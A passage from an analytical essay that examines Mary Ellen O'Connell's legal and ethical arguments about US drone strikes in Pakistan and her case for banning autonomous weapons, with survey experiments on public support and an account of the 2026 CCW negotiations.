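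She also suspects that the CIA's role helps explain the number of deaths, since its officers have no training in the laws of war and, she says, judge success by how many names they cross off a list. Her own interviews make the contrast with the military less clear. A former CIA lawyer told her that the agency made every decision to fire, but a former Air Force drone commander said that all drone operations were joint. The commander added that he had not had a single day's training in the law of armed conflict in 17 years of active duty.

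### Whether the strikes fuel militancy

Kilcullen and Exum argued that every civilian death alienates a family and brings the militants new recruits. O'Connell adds that Mehsud's followers soon regrouped under two new leaders and that militants were still regularly carrying out deadly attacks. She also cites *How Terrorist Groups End* (2008), by Seth Jones and Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation, which found that military force had seldom ended a terrorist group and that policing and political settlements had done so more often.

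American officials, by contrast, told Bergen and Tiedemann that the strikes had killed half of the top militant leaders in Pakistan's tribal areas, that some militants were talking of moving to Yemen or Somalia, and that the groups were killing more of their own members as suspected spies. The officials were anonymous and were praising their own programme. But Kilcullen had told Congress that some people in the tribal areas liked the strikes because they hit "the bad guys", and that the anger was greatest elsewhere in Pakistan.

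Militancy and drone strikes increased together, but this does not show which caused the other. The CIA would have had more reason to strike as the militants grew stronger, and from 2009 the Pakistani army was fighting them too. Even if the campaign was counterproductive as a whole, killing a particular commander could still have given a military advantage. O'Connell's evidence is a good reason to doubt the policy, but it is weaker evidence that any one strike was militarily unnecessary.

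### Distance and the person at the controls

O'Connell's Pakistan study also contains a psychological explanation for the deaths. She soon returned to it in *Seductive Drones* (O'Connell, 2011), where she argued that the mere existence of armed drones may be lowering inhibitions against killing. She made two claims, one about the people who operate drones and one about the presidents who send them.

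O'Connell's discussion of the operators draws on *On Killing* (1996) by Dave Grossman, a US Army lieutenant colonel who studied how armies overcome most people's reluctance to kill. Grossman took three factors from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers thought they were giving dangerous electric shocks to a stranger. The factors were the demands of an authority, "group absolution" (sharing responsibility among many people) and distance from the victim. Besides physical distance, he described emotional distance, which can come from differences of class or culture, a belief in one's own moral superiority, or a mechanical buffer such as a screen or a sniper's sight.

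O'Connell finds nearly all of this in the drone programme. Her example is a Christian pilot in her twenties who lives in suburban Las Vegas, uses a monitor to find targets in rural Muslim Pakistan, and then goes home to help her children with homework. A bomber pilot also sees the target on a screen, but he is above the place he is attacking and knows that someone may shoot him down. O'Connell thinks these kinds of distance likely contribute to the high number of unintended deaths.

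The theory is plausible, but Grossman published it before the United States had armed drones, and O'Connell applies it to drone crews by analogy. She doesn't compare how readily drone crews and other pilots fire in similar circumstances. Some features of the work could also make crews more careful. A drone crew can watch a house for many hours and wait for any children to leave without fearing for their own lives. Barnidge suggests that decisions may be more objective when nobody can shoot back, and that military lawyers can watch the same pictures as the crew. O'Connell's Air Force source told her that a thousand people might see the video. Barnidge would count such an audience as a safeguard, but on Grossman's theory, sharing responsibility among so many people could leave nobody feeling responsible.

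Long surveillance may also reduce emotional distance, because the crew see a man with his family before they kill him. That could leave them badly distressed afterward, but their distress would not show that they had hesitated to kill him. A test of O'Connell's claim would have to compare decisions to fire.

### Presidents and the public

Her second claim is that for a decade American presidents used military force in places where they probably would not have done so without drones. The history fits this fairly well. The United States fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda bases in Sudan and Afghanistan in 1998 but did not keep up those attacks, whereas with drones it carried out hundreds of strikes over many years. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) links the sharp increase in strikes in 2008 to political pressure at home. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were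 losing support, and drones let the United States keep attacking militants without risking more American lives.

Presidents have also taken those risks. O'Connell and Boyd report in *Drone Technology and the Trump Doctrine* that President Trump sent Navy SEALs on two ground raids in Yemen in early 2017, and that about a dozen people died in the second. The raids show that a president willing to use force in Yemen did not need a drone to do it, but they do not refute the claim, since two raids are far fewer than hundreds of strikes.

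Nobody can observe what Bush or Obama would have done without drones, but researchers can test one part of the explanation. Walsh and Schulzke ran a series of experiments to test whether voters support an attack more readily when no American can die in it. For the first, the survey company YouGov recruited a representative sample of 1,000 American adults. Participants imagined being the secretary of defence and made five choices, each between two proposed attacks. The researchers randomly varied six features of each attack, including the weapon, the aim, the chance of success and the risk to civilians.

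People preferred drone strikes to attacks by ground troops, whether they were Democrats or Republicans. The effect was moderate, about as large as the effect of a better chance of success or a lower risk to civilians. They showed no statistically significant preference between drones and crewed aircraft.

Walsh and Schulzke ran a second experiment with another 1,000 people from YouGov and 1,202 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read a news story about an American plan to attack al-Qaeda bases in Yemen, which differed only in whether the attack would use drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. The odds of giving the attack the strongest support were lower among those who read about paratroopers than among those who read about drones, by 28 per cent in the YouGov sample and about 36 per cent in the Mechanical Turk sample. Drones and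 crewed aircraft again received similar support. Many people backed the attack regardless of how it would be carried out, so drones added to support that was already high.

Two of the later experiments count against the idea that drones make the public reckless. People were still reluctant to support military action with drones when it had little chance of success. They also expressed more regret about civilian deaths when the researchers had led them to expect few, and people tend to expect few from precise weapons.

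Even the moderate preference for drones may come partly from the design of the experiments. A government may choose drones because a place is especially dangerous for soldiers, so people who read about a drone strike may imagine a different conflict from people who read about paratroopers. In *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, McDonald and Walsh (2020) told people in three new experiments that the weather had decided the choice of weapon, and support for drones and ground troops then did not differ. James Igoe Walsh was an author of both works. The later one is a serious reason to doubt that drones by themselves make voters more supportive of war.

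These results weaken one explanation of O'Connell's claim but do not disprove the claim, because surveys of ordinary Americans cannot measure what a president cares about. The CIA's campaign in Pakistan was covert, and a president who does not have to ask the public for support may care more about avoiding a dead or captured pilot than about opinion polls.

If drones made force easier to use, that would not always be bad. Walsh and Schulzke note that drones could make it easier to help an ally or to intervene for humanitarian reasons, and fear of casualties can keep a government from acting even when it has good grounds. In their first experiment, people were at least as willing to approve an attack to stop genocide as one against terrorists. O'Connell replies that policy-makers overestimate what lethal force can achieve against terrorism, and that international law sets a high standard for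 using it, which reflects a moral as well as a legal norm. Her worry about temptation therefore depends on her legal argument, because if a strike is lawful and justified, the crew's safety is a good reason to use a drone.

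## Why does she say a human must make the decision to kill?

A person still decides to fire a combat drone's weapons, but an autonomous weapon fires without a person making that decision. In *Banning Autonomous Killing*, O'Connell (2014) defines autonomous weapons much as the US Defense Department does. When she began the research in 2010, predictions for the first fully autonomous weapon ranged from 2015 to 2050. Her main worry is that the last human decision could come months or years before anyone dies.

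### Necessity and conscience

O'Connell starts from the general rule that killing is prohibited, in peace and in war, with a narrow exception for real necessity. She traces this idea to Augustine and Aquinas. A soldier with a legal right to kill must still judge whether it is morally right to do so, and on rare occasions his conscience may tell him to defy the law. He must also answer for a wrong decision. A machine has no conscience, and no court can convict it, because the law on unlawful killing requires a guilty state of mind. O'Connell concludes that a human must make the decision "at or very near the time of the lethal impact".

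O'Connell would require a human decision even if machines made no mistakes. She recalls that sceptics once thought computers could never make the subjective judgements needed to win at chess, and she thinks computers may well learn to do what experienced battlefield lawyers do. She doubts that anyone can program a conscience, but even if someone did, she would not let the machine decide, because nobody could hold it accountable.

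She can therefore accept much of what defenders of autonomous weapons say. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist whose work the US Army has funded, believes software can assess proportionality and recognise surrender. Kenneth Anderson, her opponent in the 2010 drone debate, and the law professor Matthew Waxman expect robots to make more accurate life-and-death decisions than people, in both war and medicine. Suppose they are right, and an autonomous weapon would kill two civilians in an attack where soldiers would kill ten. O'Connell would still have to prefer the soldiers, and the 2014 chapter does not explain what would justify the eight additional deaths.

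O'Connell (2023) gives an answer based on human dignity in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*. She writes that American slaughterhouses use robots to begin killing cattle, and that no human conscience attends to the killing once someone has chosen the group of animals. She fears the same for people. In her view, a machine could imitate compassion without feeling it, so even a badly disturbed soldier's decision would respect the victim more than "any mechanized form of slaughter".

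This explains why it might be wrong for a machine to pick out a particular person to die. It is a much less convincing reason to let eight more civilians die, since they also have dignity and a right to life. Soldiers also don't always give each victim the attention she has in mind. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates never sees the people it kills, and O'Connell herself argues that distance makes drone crews too ready to fire, even though they decide moments before the impact.

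A better reason to want a conscience close to the killing is that the law only sets an upper limit on violence. A soldier may realise that the enemy fighter in his sights is a terrified boy and hold his fire, although he could lawfully shoot. Programmers could give a weapon stricter rules than the law requires, but they would have to anticipate a case like the boy's. Arkin's point about obedience to the law does not address this argument, because the soldier who spares the boy is doing more than the law requires.

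### Who answers for the death?

In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two specialists in the law of war, disputed the last step of her argument. They wrote that humans are never really out of the loop, because people decide when and where to deploy a weapon and what limits to program into it. In their view, making those decisions earlier than usual does not make them unlawful.

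O'Connell replies that Schmitt and Thurnher admit the gap in time but ignore its consequences. They offer no evidence that today's targeting rules, which developed around people who were involved in each attack, will work when people are far removed from the attack.

It matters a great deal how far the human decision is removed from the killing. An officer who sends a weapon for twenty minutes over a stretch of desert that contains only enemy tanks has already made the judgement the law requires, and it is hard to see what a second decision would add. If he releases it for six months over a populated region, he cannot weigh the harm to civilians, because he does not know who will be there. O'Connell's objection is right in the second case, but a treaty could address it by limiting how long and how widely a weapon may search, without requiring a human decision just before each death.

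A computer's inability to form a criminal intention matters less than O'Connell suggests, because no one proposes prosecuting the weapon itself. A commander who knowingly used a weapon that could not tell soldiers from civilians would be guilty. The cases are difficult when the commander took reasonable care and the weapon did something he could not foresee.

*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes what may be such a case. In July 2026, Russian operators programmed a drone with experimental AI to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. The drone, which had no link to an operator, failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent, and the operators had chosen a type of target but no particular victim. Command responsibility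 is little help to a prosecutor, because it holds commanders responsible for crimes by their subordinates, and a drone cannot commit a crime.

So there is a gap in accountability, though part of it predates autonomous weapons. When a guided missile's steering fails and it hits a house, usually nobody goes to prison either, although the state that fired it may owe compensation. Autonomous weapons could make such deaths far more common, which is a reason for the stricter duties on states and manufacturers that Castellanos-Jankiewicz proposes, as well as for O'Connell's ban.

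### The rule she proposed

Her treaty would require people to make "any decision for the near-time application of offensive lethal force", against human beings or property. She leaves the exact time to negotiators, but suggests requiring more time when the target is a single enemy fighter than when it is a squadron of attack drones. Presumably she means time for a person to think, since a longer gap between decision and death would defeat the purpose of the requirement.

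The rule would affect old weapons such as land mines, which go off when someone steps on them, perhaps years after a soldier buried them. It would therefore reinforce the 1997 Ottawa Convention against anti-personnel mines, and O'Connell hopes that even states outside the convention might consider themselves bound. The rule might also require changes to intercontinental ballistic missiles. A person decides to launch one, but nobody can call it back during the many minutes before it lands. She thinks a ban could push engineers to develop a way to abort the strike.

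Such a missile is not autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, because a person selects the target. O'Connell's rule covers it because she cares about whether a human can still prevent the deaths. Her position is consistent, but it makes the treaty harder to negotiate, because nuclear powers would worry that an enemy might learn to send the abort signal.

She would allow more automation in defensive systems such as Iron Dome, which Israel uses to shoot down incoming rockets, as long as they operate on the state's own territory or the high seas. The exception is sensible because a rocket has no right to life and may leave only seconds to react. But the geographical condition doesn't suit it well. An automatic gun that shot people crossing a border would meet this condition, while a battery protecting troops abroad from missiles would not. An exception for weapons that attack only other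 weapons would follow her reasoning more closely.

Richard Jackson, a Pentagon lawyer, objected that states cannot write a treaty about a technology not yet in use. O'Connell answered with the example of blinding lasers. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty, banned them in a 1995 protocol before any army had used them. She thinks states may find it easier to give up a weapon they do not have. The precedent disproves Jackson's general claim, but states gave up little by banning blinding lasers. Autonomy could improve almost every kind of weapon, and a Pentagon official said in 2007 that air-to-air combat would require it. Compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to check, because the ban would apply to the program loaded on a weapon. O'Connell concedes that a program is "quite intangible" compared with a mine.

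O'Connell judged the ban's prospects by three conditions that the political scientist Ann Florini had set out for the spread of a new international norm. The norm needs prominent supporters, it has to fit existing norms, and the political environment must favour it. By 2013 Human Rights Watch had taken up the cause, and Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, had called for a moratorium. O'Connell also thought a ban was a natural next step for arms control and human rights law. But the political environment was unfavourable, because states were buying drones and defence contractors wanted to sell them. She hoped for a popular movement like the campaign against land mines, which had Princess Diana's support, and thought that negotiations might help create a customary rule even if they produced no treaty.

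### Natural law and unpredictable machines

In 2014 O'Connell admitted that the case for her norm under existing law rested on "inference and analogy". In 2023 she wrote that existing law already forbids autonomous weapons, so a treaty would help educate engineers and buyers but is "not a necessity". She had come to rely on natural law, the theory that some legal rules follow from moral truths and bind governments whether or not they agree. She places the prohibition on force and the basic protections for people in war among these rules, and she argues that no new treaty, custom or reinterpretation can weaken them.

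O'Connell holds that no government can change the right to life, so she has a quick answer to people who say autonomous weapons are inevitable and the law should adapt. States that use them will be breaking the law, as she thinks states did when they bombed undefended cities from the first military aircraft. But the permanence of a rule does not settle what it prohibits. Someone could agree that the right to life is permanent and still think it supports using whichever weapon kills the fewest civilians. To derive a ban on autonomous weapons from that right, she still needs her arguments about conscience and accountability, or a new one about unpredictability.

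O'Connell's new argument is that a learning program develops its own ways of reaching decisions, which even its makers cannot foresee. She imagines a weapon programmed to target members of Islamic State. It might "learn" to attack anti-government protesters in Iran, because the Iranian state also calls them terrorists, watches them and imprisons them. Since nobody can rule this out, she says, lawyers must treat such weapons as potentially indiscriminate, which is a ground for a ban under the CCW.

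A weapon can be unpredictable without being indiscriminate, however. A weapon is indiscriminate if its users cannot aim it at a military target or limit its effects. A land mine is entirely predictable but still indiscriminate, because it will kill a child as readily as a soldier. Engineers might be unable to say which tank in a column a weapon will hit, or why, but still know from thousands of trials that it hits tanks and not buses. O'Connell quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher who wrote for the UN's disarmament institute, but he condemned only the "unrestricted employment" of a "completely unpredictable" weapon.

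She also says that learning can override any limits in the original program. But engineers can stop a system from learning before they deploy it, and separate software can keep it inside a fixed area. Her worry is better founded where the battlefield differs from the tests. Smoke, damaged sensors or an enemy's disguises may cause errors that did not appear in testing, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that learning systems sometimes exploit opportunities their designers never considered. It would be sensible to ban weapons whose errors nobody can estimate for the place where they will operate. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable systems.

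O'Connell's most original point in 2023 concerns the start of a war. The American government had told other states in Geneva that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties. She replies that this argument is about how to fight and leaves out whether there should be any fighting. A weapon patrolling a tense border might fire on a foreign patrol with perfect accuracy and set off a war that neither government chose. Obeying the rules on targeting would not make the attack lawful. This is a strong argument for keeping such weapons away from borders in peacetime, but a weak one against using them in an existing war, such as the one in Ukraine.

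To define human control, O'Connell turns to conditions set out by Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons. A person must fully understand the context of the specific attack, be able to notice unexpected changes, have time to deliberate, and have the power to suspend or abort the attack. O'Connell says this "amounts to a ban on autonomous systems", and she is right, because a person who met all the conditions would be making the decision himself. Sharkey's test is clearer than her own "near-time" rule because he specifies what the person must be able to do. It is also very demanding, since few artillery crews are fully aware of what is happening where their shells land.

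### Where the law stands in late 2026

States can no longer ban autonomous weapons before anyone uses them, as they did with blinding lasers. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, in 2024, probably the first deaths of their kind.

On 4 September 2026 the CCW's expert group agreed by consensus on elements for a possible legal instrument. The group described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and causing loss of life without intervention by an operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the law professor Aurel Sari points out that the word "capable" might cover separate sensors and computers that merely could contribute to an attack. The group's text deals with human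 control before and during deployment. But Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once jamming cuts a drone's link, only what people did before the launch would count. On his reading, the text is closer to Schmitt and Thurnher's position than to O'Connell's.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva in November. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed negotiations on new rules, and campaigners say most states supported work towards a treaty. But the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes from a treaty supporter's viewpoint how the wording changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still told states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past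 three the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

States now have until 2028 to produce a text. Its rules could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could be seen less favorably. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. His support and Pope Leo XIV's give the ban the prominence that Florini's first condition requires, but the political environment is at least as hostile as it was in 2013.

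Supporters could take the matter to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold its own consultations on autonomous weapons, which took place in New York in May 2025. Its resolutions do not bind states, but it could open treaty negotiations without Russia's agreement. Some campaigners would also accept a narrower ban. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the Red Cross's law blog on 3 December 2026, calls for a specific prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. Such a ban would fit O'Connell's argument from dignity better than her own rule does, because her rule also protects property.

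American policy on autonomous weapons is in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It permits autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The government has explained that this does not mean manual control of the weapon. O'Connell thinks the standard falls short of a commander's legal duty to oversee his operations. The Pentagon's terms were still in dispute in July 2026, when Tan (2026) argued for updating them in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

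The department is meanwhile organising to use more of these weapons. On 30 September Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).
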